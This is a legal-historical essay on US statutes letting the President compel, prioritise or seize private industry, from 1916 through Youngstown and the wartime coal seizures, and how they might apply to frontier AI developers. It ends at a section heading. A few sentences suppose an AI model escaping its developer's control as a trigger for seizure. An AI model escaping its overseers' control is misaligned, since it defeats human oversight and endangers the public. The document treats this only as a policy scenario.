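# Federal seizure and direction powers as models for a statute controlling AI developers

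## What federal seizure and direction powers are, and which still exist

Federal seizure and direction powers are laws that let the President compel a private company to serve a public need. Depending on the statute, the President can place orders that the company may not refuse, decide which customers it supplies, or take over its plants and property. Congress passed the first of the modern laws in 1916, with Europe at war, and added others during the two world wars and the early Cold War. Congress wrote them with ships, shells and steel in mind. Several have since lapsed, but others remain in the U.S. Code.

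AI has renewed interest in federal seizure and direction powers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and public calls to nationalize AI developers followed later in the year. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, is an unusual target for these powers. Its most valuable possession is a set of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, stored in files that anyone with access can copy. The chips and data centers it uses (its compute) often belong to another company. A power to take over a factory therefore might not give the government what it wanted, and Congress might not be able to fix the problem by adding "AI" to an old statute.

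### From a priority order to a transfer of title

The powers differ mainly in how much ownership a company loses. One imaginary steelmaker can illustrate all of them.

The priority order, also called a rated order, is at the light end of these powers. The government issues it under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppose a factory building armored vehicles places a priority-rated order for steel plate. The steelmaker has to roll that plate before it rolls plate for a washing-machine company that ordered earlier. The steelmaker loses only control over which orders it fills first. It still owns the mill, and it owns the plate until it sells it to the vehicle factory in the ordinary way.

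An allocation goes further, because the government decides how a whole supply of some material, service or facility is divided among users. For example, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Utilization of industry*, lets the President require every steel producer in the country to make the same percentage of its output available to firms with orders for steel that the armed forces need. The buyers can be private manufacturers, so the government may never own the steel. Each producer keeps its mill, and keeps title to its steel until the sale.

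Under a compulsory order, the government itself becomes a customer that the company cannot refuse. Our steelmaker might receive an order for shell casings, which it has never made. Under Section 18, it must still fill the order if the President determines that the mill "can be readily converted" to the work. The company keeps the mill and supplies the casings for "fair and just compensation". If it willfully refuses, its officers risk prison and the government may take possession of the plant. Compulsory and priority orders overlap in practice, because a Section 18 order also takes precedence over other orders, and Title I also lets the government require a company to accept a rated order. The clearer difference is that Title I does not let the government take over the plant of a company that refuses.

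In a plant seizure, the government takes possession of the mill and operates it, but the company remains the owner, and under Section 18 the government pays it rent. A seizure can change little about how a company runs. When President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, his order left the managers in their jobs, kept the companies' contracts in effect and allowed them to keep paying dividends. It also provided for the return of the mills once the government no longer needed them.

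In the remaining forms the owner can lose title as well as possession:

- Requisition reaches movable things. An official orders the steelmaker to give up a stock of ingots or a rolling machine, and the government settles the payment afterwards. Usually title passes to the government, though it may take only the use of the machine for a time.
- Condemnation goes through a court. The government files a case to acquire the land under the mill, say, and the court fixes the compensation. The United States ends up as the owner.
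- Vesting applies to foreign-owned property. If a company in an enemy country holds the steelmaker's shares, an executive order can transfer those shares to the United States, which can then vote them or sell them. An enemy owner has no constitutional right to payment.

Blocking, like vesting, targets foreign interests, but it is milder. The government freezes the foreign company's shares, and the owner keeps title but cannot sell or use them without a licence.

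This ordering is only a rough guide to how much each form would harm a company. Requisition transfers title and plant seizure does not, but a steelmaker would much rather lose one truckload of ingots permanently than its whole mill for a year. The government also can't move from one form to the next at will, because each rests on its own statute with its own trigger, the event or official finding that must exist before anyone may use the power.

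### Why the President needs a statute

The main authority on this point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court case that arose from Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers of America could not agree on new contracts. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, as did the Wage Stabilization Board, to which Truman referred it in December. The union then called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger the supply of weapons. A few hours before the deadline he issued Executive Order 10340, which directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as operating managers for the United States.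 Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court ruled for them on April 30, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and on June 2, fifty-five days after the order, the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found that no act of Congress supplied it. Two statutes, the Defense Production Act and Section 18, did allow the President to take property, but Truman had used neither, and the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It said the Defense Production Act's procedure was too slow and complicated for an emergency that was hours away. Black added that in 1947 Congress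 had voted down a proposal to let the President seize plants in labor emergencies.

Without a statute, the seizure had to rest on the Constitution. The government argued that the President had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe, citing his position as Commander in Chief and earlier seizures. Black rejected the military argument, writing that taking private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He replied to the precedents that even if earlier Presidents had seized businesses without a statute, Congress had not thereby lost its own authority. Truman's order also cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, but the proclamation did not make the seizure lawful. Black affirmed that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use, and he treated its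 power to adopt the policies in Truman's order as beyond question.

Black's rule is cleaner than the case as a whole. The Court divided six to three, and the Justices in the majority wrote separately. Felix Frankfurter, who attached a table of past seizure laws to his opinion, joined Black's but thought the separation of powers more complicated and flexible than Black had made it look. The opinion that later courts have relied on most is Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential action into three categories:

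1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then at its greatest, because it combines his own powers with everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The President can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is sure who does.
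3. The action conflicts with what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided. Here the President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he has only his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already passed laws on seizing property, and Truman had followed none of them.

It is harder to predict which category a court would put the seizure of an AI developer in if no statute authorized it. The government's lawyers would presumably argue that Congress has never dealt with seizing AI companies, which points to the twilight category. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress has passed several seizure laws, each with conditions, and let others expire, so a President who ignores those conditions is in the same position as Truman. The company's argument seems stronger, at least where the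 government wants possession of a business. It is weaker if officials want something the old laws did not address, such as a halt to a training run, because it is then less clear that the President would be defying a choice Congress had made.

*Youngstown* also bears on how soon a company could get relief from a court. The government argued that the steel companies should wait and seek compensation later. The Court disagreed, partly because earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking, and partly because the damage from seizing an operating business would be hard to measure. An AI developer could make a stronger argument against waiting, since later payment would not undo the copying of its weights.

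The government can also gain influence over a company by agreement, as it has done recently. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel that the Trump administration announced in August 2025, and with the "golden share" it obtained in U.S. Steel, which reportedly gives it a say in certain corporate decisions. Some companies may agree to such deals under duress, but a company that has formally consented is unlikely to sue, so courts may never test the legal basis. An AI developer under enough pressure might also consent, and the limits in the seizure statutes would then hardly matter.

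### Which powers survive

The table lists the main statutes in order of enactment. "Stat." means the Statutes at Large, where each law appears as Congress passed it, and "U.S.C." means the U.S. Code.

| Statute | Year | Citation | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Act, section 120 | 1916 | 39 Stat. 213; successor at 10 U.S.C. 4882 | Compulsory orders, plant seizure | In force through its successor, for war or when war is imminent |
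| Naval Emergency Fund provision | 1917 | 39 Stat. 1192; 50 U.S.C. 82 | Compulsory orders for ships and war material, plant seizure | In force, for wartime |
| Trading with the Enemy Act | 1917 | 40 Stat. 411; 50 U.S.C. 4301 and following | Blocking and vesting of foreign-owned property | In force; since 1977, new uses require a state of war |
| Selective Training and Service Act, section 9 | 1940 | 54 Stat. 892 | Compulsory orders, plant seizure | Lapsed after the Second World War |
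| War Labor Disputes Act | 1943 | 57 Stat. 163 | Plant seizure in labor disputes | Lapsed in 1947 |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | 1948 | 62 Stat. 625; 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Compulsory orders, plant seizure, steel allocation | In force |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | 1950 | 64 Stat. 798; 50 U.S.C. 4511 and following | Priority orders, allocation | In force until December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |
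| Defense Production Act, Title II | 1950 | 64 Stat. 798 | Requisition, condemnation | Lapsed in 1953 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | 1977 | 91 Stat. 1626; 50 U.S.C. 1701 and following | Blocking of foreign interests in property; vesting only in armed hostilities or after an attack | In force |

The President can still place compulsory orders and seize the plant of a company that refuses one. The Defense Production Act's general power to take equipment and materials permanently from an American owner no longer exists, nor does the wartime power to seize a plant because of a strike. Agencies can still condemn land under other laws, but that would be of little help to an official who wanted model weights. The vesting power also remains, but it applies only to foreign-owned property, so it would not reach the leading American AI developers.

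Section 18 is the survivor closest to what Truman did, and it has no expiry date. Title I is in a shakier position, although it is the power that recent Presidents have actually used. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* recounts, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second Trump administration has invoked it to increase domestic mineral and energy production, among other goals. (Some of these uses relied on other parts of the Act, which let the government pay for new production capacity.)

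Yet most of the Act is temporary. It has had a sunset clause from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and in December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved it to December 11. President Trump signed that bill on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. A few provisions are permanent, but the only one in Title I bars the President from imposing wage and price controls without Congress's approval.

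A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years. Another short extension is possible, since government funding also runs out on December 11. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass full-year spending bills, another stopgap or a mixture of the two, and any of these could include a new expiration date for the Act. If Congress doesn't extend the Act, the priority and allocation powers in Title I will lapse that day, but the older and harsher powers in Section 18 and 10 U.S.C. 4882 will stay in force.

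## Compulsory orders backed by seizure, 1916 to 1941

Congress first authorized compulsory orders in 1916, with seizure and prosecution for companies that refused them, and it copied the scheme several times in later decades. A company that fills the order keeps its plant, so the seizure power works mostly as a threat. In his opinion in the Supreme Court's steel seizure case, Justice Frankfurter counted at least sixteen times between 1916 and 1952 that Congress had authorized the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities. He wrote that Congress usually attached conditions to this power, such as an owner's refusal to meet the government's supply needs.

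### Section 120 of the National Defense Act

Congress passed the National Defense Act in June 1916, ten months before the United States entered the First World War. The wording of Section 120 now in force dates from 1993, when Congress enacted it as 10 U.S.C. 2538. Congress amended it a year later and renumbered it as section 4882 in a law of January 2021. The current text, headed *Industrial mobilization*, has six subsections.

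Subsection (a) lets the President order "necessary products or materials" through the head of any department "in time of war or when war is imminent", so the customer need not be the military. The goods must be of a type that the company usually makes or can make. A typewriter company could receive an order for rifle parts if its machines can cut them. The section doesn't define "necessary" or "imminent", and it doesn't require the President to publish a finding first.

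Subsection (b) requires the company to comply and to put the order ahead of every order placed in any other way, including ordinary government contracts. The duty also falls on the company's "responsible head", so executives can be held personally responsible.

Subsection (c) allows the government to take immediate possession of a plant if its owner or operator refuses to do any of the following:

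- give the order precedence
- make the kind, quantity or quality of arms or supplies ordered
- furnish them at a reasonable price, as determined by the head of the department

The last of these leaves little room for bargaining, because the government sets the price it pays and a company that holds out for more counts as refusing. The government can take only a plant that is equipped to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or one that the department head believes the company could readily convert to make them. A company with no such plant still commits a crime if it refuses an order, but the government cannot seize anything from it under this section.

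Subsection (d) allows the government to use a seized plant to make products needed in wartime. Subsection (e) requires it to pay "fair and just compensation" for goods and "a fair and just rental" for a plant. Under subsection (f), anyone who fails to comply faces up to three years in prison and a fine. The section sets no formula for the rent and no deadline for returning the plant.

### The naval law of 1917

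In March 1917 Congress gave the President similar powers over ships and war material. They remain in the U.S. Code at 50 U.S.C. 82, titled *Procurement of Ships and Material During War*. This law applies only "in time of war", so an imminent war isn't enough, and the President can place orders only within the amounts Congress has appropriated.

In other respects it is harsher than Section 120. The President may modify or cancel existing contracts for ships and war material, and may demand all or part of a factory's output. He may also take over any factory, or part of one, whether or not the government has a contract with its owner. The owner need not have refused anything. (The statute calls this a power to "requisition" factories, although it is a plant seizure in the sense used here.)

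The President also sets the compensation. An owner who rejects the amount receives half of it and must sue for the rest. Suppose the President values the use of a shipyard at $100 million and the owner thinks it is worth $160 million. The owner receives $50 million and sues. If the court agrees with the owner, it awards another $110 million. If the court decides on $90 million, the owner gets only $40 million more and ends up with less than the President offered. Even an owner with a strong case must go without at least half the money during the suit, which is a considerable incentive to settle.

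A legal state of war can continue after the fighting ends, and these powers would continue with it. In July 1947, almost two years after Japan's surrender, Congress provided that the war had ended for the purposes of this section.

### Smith and Wesson, 1918

President Woodrow Wilson seized eleven industrial facilities during the First World War, by Frankfurter's count. One belonged to Smith and Wesson, a gun maker in Springfield, Massachusetts, that was producing revolvers for the Army. *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, a report datelined August 30 and held by Utah Digital Newspapers, describes the company's formal refusal to follow a decision of the National War Labor Board, a federal body that settled disputes in war industries. The company told the Secretary of War that its history had been unusually free of labor trouble and that it saw no reason to adopt the board's "fantastic method"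 of dealing with employees.

Wilson was facing defiance from workers at the same time. In *Woodrow Wilson to the District Lodge No. 55*, he warned machinists who were resisting an arbitrator's award that agreements would become "mere scraps of paper" if the government tolerated such conduct, and he also mentioned Smith and Wesson. The New Zealand Herald's *Disloyal Strikers* (1918) reported in late September that he had sanctioned the takeover because the company would not accept the board's decision.

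The details of the takeover are less certain. A post in the collectors' forum thread *S&W 1917 vs. Colt 1917* says that a government-backed corporation called the National Operating Company took control on September 13, and that Army delivery reports show little effect on revolver output. A forum post is weak evidence, though the date fits the newspaper reports. The armistice came about two months after the takeover.

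The seizure of Smith and Wesson fits Section 120 badly. The company had reportedly rejected a labor ruling, whereas the statute requires a refusal to fill an order, give it priority, or accept the price. As early as 1918, the government was using a power over supply to enforce a decision about working conditions. Frankfurter wrote that in all eleven cases Wilson "acted, or at least purported to act," under authority from Congress, and the qualification seems apt here.

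### Section 9 and the North American seizure

By September 1940 the United States was rearming but was not at war. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the law that created the first peacetime draft, therefore dropped the 1916 requirement of war or imminent war. Otherwise Congress kept most of the 1916 scheme. Orders were obligatory and took precedence, refusal exposed a company to seizure and its officers to prison, and the government owed fair compensation. But Congress now allowed only the War and Navy Departments to place these orders, and it kept laws on safety and employment standards in force for workers in a seized plant.

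As first enacted, Section 9 still applied only when the company refused. It did not cover a plant whose owner was willing to produce but whose workers had walked out, a gap that Congress closed in 1943. The best-known seizure of this period involved such a plant.

North American Aviation built military aircraft at Inglewood, near Los Angeles. The United Auto Workers won the right to represent the company's workers in March 1941, by 70 votes. L.A. Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011) dates the start of the strike to June 5 and President Franklin Roosevelt's threat to take over the plant to June 6. On the morning of June 9, about 2,000 pickets stopped some 1,000 men from returning to work, according to Papers Past's *Strike Broken*. Police fired tear gas, the pickets threw the canisters back, and troops moved in.

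*Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941), signed at 10:40 that morning, directed the Secretary of War to take possession of the plant and operate it. Roosevelt reasoned that the company had contracts for aircraft vital to defense, that the government owned machinery and unfinished planes inside the plant, and that the union had broken an agreement by striking before federal mediation was over. He relied on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and on his position as Commander in Chief, and he cited the unlimited national emergency he had proclaimed on May 27. He did not name Section 9 or any other statute.

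Attorney General Robert Jackson defended the North American seizure. *Army Takes Over Plant*, on Papers Past, reports that he said the situation looked more like an insurrection than a strike. Eleven years later, as a Justice in the steel case, he explained why the seizure was not a precedent for Truman. In a footnote to his opinion (copy hosted by NYU Law), he called the 1941 seizure "entirely consistent with congressional policy", because Section 9 had authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders. He conceded that the company might have objected "on technical grounds", but it had all but consented, since its managers admitted they had lost control of the situation. He also declined to be bound by what he called "earlier partisan advocacy".

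The objection had substance, because North American had not refused an order and Congress had made refusal the condition for seizure. Frankfurter was less generous than Jackson. Of the twelve seizures Roosevelt ordered before June 1943, Frankfurter found that existing law had sanctioned three and that six had followed the declaration of war in December 1941. The other three, apparently including North American, came between June and December 1941, and he considered them too few and too isolated to establish a presidential power. No court ruled on the Inglewood seizure at the time, and because the owner acquiesced, nobody had much reason to ask for a ruling.

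### Who ran the plants and who kept the profits

After the government took possession of the Inglewood plant, the Army gave armed protection to people who wanted to work and decided which of them could. Photographs in Calisphere (1941) from June 10 show returned workers finishing training planes, guarded by soldiers with fixed bayonets. By the next day the Army had suspended seven workers pending an investigation, including two members of the union's bargaining committee, according to a caption in another Calisphere record. Roosevelt's order let the Secretary of War run the plant through anyone he chose and required him to employ a civilian adviser on industrial relations. It did not require him to remove the company's managers. It directed him to produce the aircraft that the company's contracts already required, so the plant's task did not change.

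The order left the Secretary of War to settle the company's compensation, and any changes to its contracts, in further orders. Section 120 is a little more definite, since it entitles the owner to rent. Rent would presumably replace the plant's profits while the government operates it, so the owner would not share in any gains or losses during that time. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in the steel case that even a week-long seizure is a taking that requires compensation.

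Roosevelt had promised to end possession as soon as he determined that private operation would be consistent with the needs of national defense. He ordered the Army out on July 2, according to the catalog entry for *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order* (1941). The seizure lasted 23 days.

*Executive Order 8868* (Roosevelt, 1941) used the same test for return in August, when the Navy took over a shipbuilder. In October, *Executive Order 8928* (Roosevelt, 1941) was more explicit about force. It authorized "the use of troops" at the New Jersey plants of Air Associates, and possession was to end once the President decided that national defense no longer required it. None of these orders set a deadline, so the President alone decided how long each seizure would last.

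The government used seizure against employers as well as strikers. In August 1942 it sent the Army into the S.A. Woods Machine Company in South Boston to make the company honor its union contract, as HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* describes.

### What the 1916 text would reach at an AI developer

If war were imminent and the government ordered a frontier AI developer to supply a model for military planning, the order would probably come from the Secretary of Commerce. In Executive Order 12742, issued in January 1991, President George H. W. Bush delegated the ordering powers under the naval law and the predecessors of section 4882. Commerce received those powers for everything except food, energy and civil transportation. Bush did not delegate the power to take plants. The secretaries can place orders only after the President makes whatever determination the statute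 requires.

Whether the developer has to comply depends on what the government asks for. A copy of the model weights, delivered to run on government machines, is arguably a "product", even if the developer has never given its weights to a customer, because section 4882 also covers things a company is capable of producing. Running the model on the developer's own systems to answer the Army's queries looks much more like a service, and section 4882 does not mention services. Title I of the Defense Production Act does, and it had been law for four decades when Congress settled on "products or materials" in 1993. The developer's lawyers would stress that difference as evidence that Congress left services out of section 4882 deliberately.

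Seizure would be harder to justify. The government would have to argue that a data center is a "plant" and that training or copying a model is "manufacturing" supplies for the armed forces. A court might accept this in a real war, but the words most naturally refer to physical production, and courts tend to read statutes with criminal penalties narrowly. It could also be unclear who had refused the order. If the developer rents its compute, the data center's owner may not have received an order, and the two sides would have to argue over whether the developer counts as the operator. The government might be able to prosecute the developer's chief executive but not seize the data center.

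The naval law avoids some of these difficulties. It defines "factory" to include a building used for "any process", which describes a data center fairly well, and it allows seizure without the owner first refusing an order. But it applies only in wartime.

Both laws are also poorly suited to stopping a developer from doing something. Congress wrote them to get more goods from companies, and neither lets the government forbid a training run or the release of a model. An official could try to prevent a training run by placing an order big enough to occupy all of the developer's compute, but section 4882 requires the products to be "necessary". Under that section, a developer that filled every order could use its spare capacity as it liked.

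The war condition is probably the biggest obstacle. If a model escaped its developer's control in peacetime, neither law would apply, however dangerous the model was. If the danger came from a foreign government, the President might be able to act on the ground that war was "imminent", and lawyers could argue about whether undeclared fighting counts as war. But the condition is not essential to the scheme, since Congress removed it in 1940 and left it out again in 1948 when it wrote Section 18 of the Selective Service Act.

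## The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943

Section 9 of the 1940 draft law let the President seize a plant when its owner refused a government order, but not when its workers struck. President Roosevelt seized struck plants anyway in 1941, and in May 1943 he took over the country's coal mines after a walkout. His executive order cited no statute. The miners struck twice more in June, while the government still held the mines.

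Congress responded with the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith-Connally Act after its sponsors, Representative Howard Smith and Senator Tom Connally. Roosevelt vetoed the bill, but both houses overrode the veto on June 25, 1943. The Act let the President seize a plant because its workers had stopped work, regardless of the owner's conduct, and made it a crime to organize a strike in a seized plant.

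### What the Act provided

Section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act added a paragraph to Section 9, the 1940 provision on compulsory orders. Before using the new power, the President had to investigate, and then find and proclaim that:

- a strike or "other labor disturbance" had interrupted the plant's operation
- the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort
- seizure was necessary to keep the plant running in the interest of the war effort

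The Act's seizure power covered any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to make or mine articles that might be useful to the war effort, even if the owner had no government contract.

Section 4 froze the terms of employment in effect when the government took possession of a plant. Under Section 5, the agency running the plant or a majority of the employees could ask the National War Labor Board, which Roosevelt had set up in January 1942 to settle wartime disputes, to change those terms. If the Board ordered a change and the President approved it, the agency had to comply. The owner could not apply, although it might have to keep paying the new wages after it got the plant back.

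Section 6 made it a crime to encourage or direct a strike, slowdown or lockout in a seized plant, or to pay strike benefits to those taking part. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. Merely stopping work or refusing a job was not a violation, so a union official could be prosecuted for telling miners to stay home, but a miner who only stayed home could not.

Section 8 applied before any seizure. The workers' representative at a war contractor had to notify the government of a dispute that seriously threatened production, and work had to continue for 30 days after the notice. If the two sides had not settled by then, the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections, held a secret ballot on whether the workers would permit an interruption of production.

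The government had to return a plant as soon as practicable, and no later than 60 days after the plant regained its earlier "productive efficiency". The Act did not specify who decided when a plant had reached that point. The President could make no new seizures after he proclaimed the end of hostilities, and the government could run the plants it already held for only six more months. Congress could end the Act sooner by a resolution of both houses, which the President could not veto.

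### How often the government used it

The best public record is the table of seizures that Justice Frankfurter attached to his U.S. Supreme Court opinion in the steel case. It lists 52 seizures in labor disputes between the Act's passage and the end of 1946, counting the soft-coal and anthracite seizures of spring 1945 separately. Forty of the seizure orders named the Act. Another nine cited the amended Section 9, which by then contained the new paragraph, and three cited neither.

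| Year | Seizures | No stoppage listed | Work resumed by the day after takeover | Workers out for longer, or again, during the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 (from June 25) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1944 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1945 | 24 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 1946 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

(One 1944 case, the San Francisco machine shops, had only sporadic stoppages and appears just in the total.)

In 30 of the 42 seizures that involved a stoppage, the workers were back by the next day. That is a good record, though some of them might have gone back anyway. It got worse after the war. In 1946 workers stayed out or struck again in four of the five seizures, perhaps because it was harder to present a strike as a betrayal of men at the front. A single seizure could also be very large, as in October 1945, when the refinery seizure covered half the country's refining capacity.

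The ten cases without a stoppage are odd, because the Act required an interruption. In eight of them, the government seized the plant to put a War Labor Board recommendation into effect, typically one that the employer would not accept. Wilson had used seizure the same way against Smith and Wesson in 1918. This use seems to have been common. Blackman (1967), in *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes*, lists 49 seizures in which the government enforced a contested ruling.

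Blackman counts 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes, but over a longer period. Frankfurter's tables contain 66 from 1917 onward, and adding the steel mills brings the total to 67. The remaining difference may come from how each man counted groups of plants seized together. The consultancy WestExec has circulated a figure of "more than four dozen" for the Second World War, which is consistent with the 51 that Frankfurter lists up to Japan's surrender.

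Frankfurter's table does not record which agency took possession in each case. Responsibility was spread across agencies, including the Interior Department, which ran the coal mines, the Navy, which ran the refineries, and the Agriculture Department, which ran the meatpacking plants. Ohly, who advised the Under Secretary of War on seizures at the time, gives the Army's side in *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (2000). The book centers on the Army's own operations, so it covers fewer cases than Frankfurter or Blackman.

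### Montgomery Ward and the meaning of "production"

Sewell Avery, chairman of the Chicago mail-order and retail company Montgomery Ward, refused to follow War Labor Board orders on the company's union contract. On April 25, 1944, Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's headquarters. The order cited no statute. Two days later soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes an earlier strike at the company, but Frankfurter lists no stoppage at the time of the seizure. The government extended the expired contract until the workers could vote on their union, and it returned the property on May 9, before any court had ruled on the seizure.

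On May 21 the government seized a Montgomery Ward manufacturing division in Springfield, Illinois, where workers had been on strike since May 5. After workers again went on strike, the government began a third seizure on December 27, 1944, under an order that cited the Act. It took over stores and other facilities in Detroit and several other cities. Time's *The Army's Here Again* reported that in Detroit alone the Board's orders would give 2,200 employees $500,000 in back pay. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in Chicago, to uphold the seizure, and Avery also wanted a court test. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the government argued that the company's long refusal to settle disputes peacefully threatened the war effort. The company replied that the Board's orders were only advisory and that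 the President was unlawfully using seizure to enforce them.

The legality of the seizure depended largely on whether Ward, a retailer, had a facility equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining". On January 27, 1945, the district court held that it did not, because Ward sold and distributed goods and, in the court's view, Congress had not covered distribution. In June a divided appeals court reversed, reading "production" broadly enough to include Ward's business. The Army returned the property on October 18, and the Supreme Court then set aside the appeals court's ruling as moot, so the question was never settled.

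An AI developer that sells access to its models, and not the models themselves, could make Ward's argument. The word "facility" in the Act would not have solved the problem, because the facility still had to be equipped to produce something.

The December seizure also achieved little that lasted. The Army introduced maintenance of membership, which required union members to stay in the union, and let workers have their dues deducted from their pay. Frankfurter's table records both changes as lasting only for the period of the seizure. The same was true of union-membership terms at Hughes Tool in Houston, which the government held for almost a year although the table lists no stoppage there. If a President seized an AI developer to impose safety rules, a hostile management might likewise drop them once it regained control, so the rules would need a legal basis that outlasted the seizure.

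### The coal mines

The coal seizures produced two Supreme Court decisions, one on who bears the losses of a seized business and one on whether workers may strike against the government.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* arose from the seizure of May 1943. The government left the mine's managers in place but made them agree to act as its agents. It also had them fly the American flag and post notices that the mine was United States property. The company got its mine back that October and sued for its operating losses. The Court of Claims awarded $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation. The Supreme Court affirmed 5–4 on April 30, 1951.

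The majority agreed that the government had taken the mine and owed compensation, but disagreed on how to measure it. Justice Black, writing for four Justices, reasoned that the government keeps the profits of a business it operates and so must bear the losses. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote on a narrower ground. He thought the government should pay for losses caused by a wage increase it had ordered, but not for every loss during a seizure. The difference hardly mattered in this case because only $2,241.26 was at stake. If the government seized an AI developer that was spending billions more than it earned, Black's approach might require it to cover the whole deficit, and Reed's only the part that officials had caused.

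The other case followed the soft-coal strike of April 1946. President Truman seized the mines in May, and Interior Secretary Julius Krug signed a contract with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, that gave the miners higher wages, a welfare and retirement fund and new safety provisions. In November Lewis gave notice that the contract was at an end, which the miners understood as a call to stop work. The government obtained a court order requiring him to withdraw the notice. He did not, and the miners walked out.

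The district court held Lewis and the union in contempt and fined him $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. Lewis called off the strike on December 7. In *United States v. United Mine Workers*, decided on March 6, 1947, the Supreme Court upheld the contempt judgments but cut the union's fine to $700,000, provided the union fully obeyed the lower court's order. Since 1932, federal law had barred courts from stopping most strikes by injunction. The majority held that this bar did not protect workers in mines the government was operating, and that even if it had, Lewis and the union had to obey the order until a court set it aside.

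Seizure thus gave the government a remedy that a private mine owner lacked. But the miners had gone back to work in May largely because Krug gave them terms that the owners had refused. Frankfurter's table records wage increases or other gains for workers in many of the seizures, so force only partly explains why they returned to work quickly.

### Why Congress let the power lapse

Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the power to seize struck plants expired that day. The Act itself ended six months later, according to Chan Robles' *Act June 25, 1943, Ch. 144, 57 Stat. 163*. The government returned the last coal mines on June 30, 1947.

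Congress had recent strikes in mind when it debated a replacement for the Act. According to Frankfurter's opinion in the Supreme Court's steel case, Congress considered and rejected a general power to seize plants when a shutdown endangered the nation's health or safety. The House voted down one version by more than three to one. Frankfurter wrote that employers and unions were both "fiercely hostile" to seizure. Employers risked losing control of their businesses, and unions risked injunctions and criminal charges. The Senate committee preferred that Congress pass a law for each emergency as it arose.

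The Taft-Hartley Act of June 1947 kept the 1943 Act's waiting period and strike ballot in altered form but dropped the power to seize the plant. In a national emergency strike, the President appoints a board of inquiry, and the Attorney General can then ask a court to halt the strike under section 208 (reprinted by J. J. Keller). The halt can last about 80 days, during which the workers vote by secret ballot on the employer's last offer. If this doesn't settle the dispute, the President reports to Congress.

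This history offers arguments both for and against a standing seizure power in an AI statute. Congress rejected such a power because it expected to have time to legislate once a strike was in sight. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because a model might escape without the weeks of warning that usually precede a coal strike. But the objection that a President could use seizure to impose terms on one side of a dispute applies equally to AI developers.

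### What the government could make workers do

The government had no general power to order the employees of a seized plant to work. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect punished workers for quitting while they owed their employer money. The exemption in Section 6 for people who merely stopped working was consistent with that principle. Taft-Hartley states the limit more explicitly by barring courts from ordering an individual employee to work without his consent.

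Officials did have indirect means of pressure, and the draft was the strongest. *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the Army's official history, reports that draft boards were told in June 1941 to cancel the deferments of strikers who impeded the defense program. In the fall of 1943 the War Department planned to induct striking coal miners and order them back to the mines. When Philadelphia transit workers struck in August 1944 against a ruling that opened jobs to Black employees, the threat of the draft helped end the strike, which had continued after the Army arrived. In the overtime dispute at the San Francisco machine shops, the government took away workers' gasoline rations as well as their deferments.

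The draft worked better as a threat than as a way to get people to work. Under a "work or fight" order of December 1944, the Army inducted more than 12,000 men who had left essential jobs or never held one. It had planned to send them back to industry but never did. Colonel Ralph Gow, who directed the Army's industrial personnel division, thought it unrealistic to expect men drafted for not working to become willing workers. In May 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft strikers in seized industries. The House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused.

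A President would need new legislation to make the same threat today, because the authority to induct people expired in 1973. Many AI researchers would also be too old for a draft or could leave the country.

### A walkout at an AI developer

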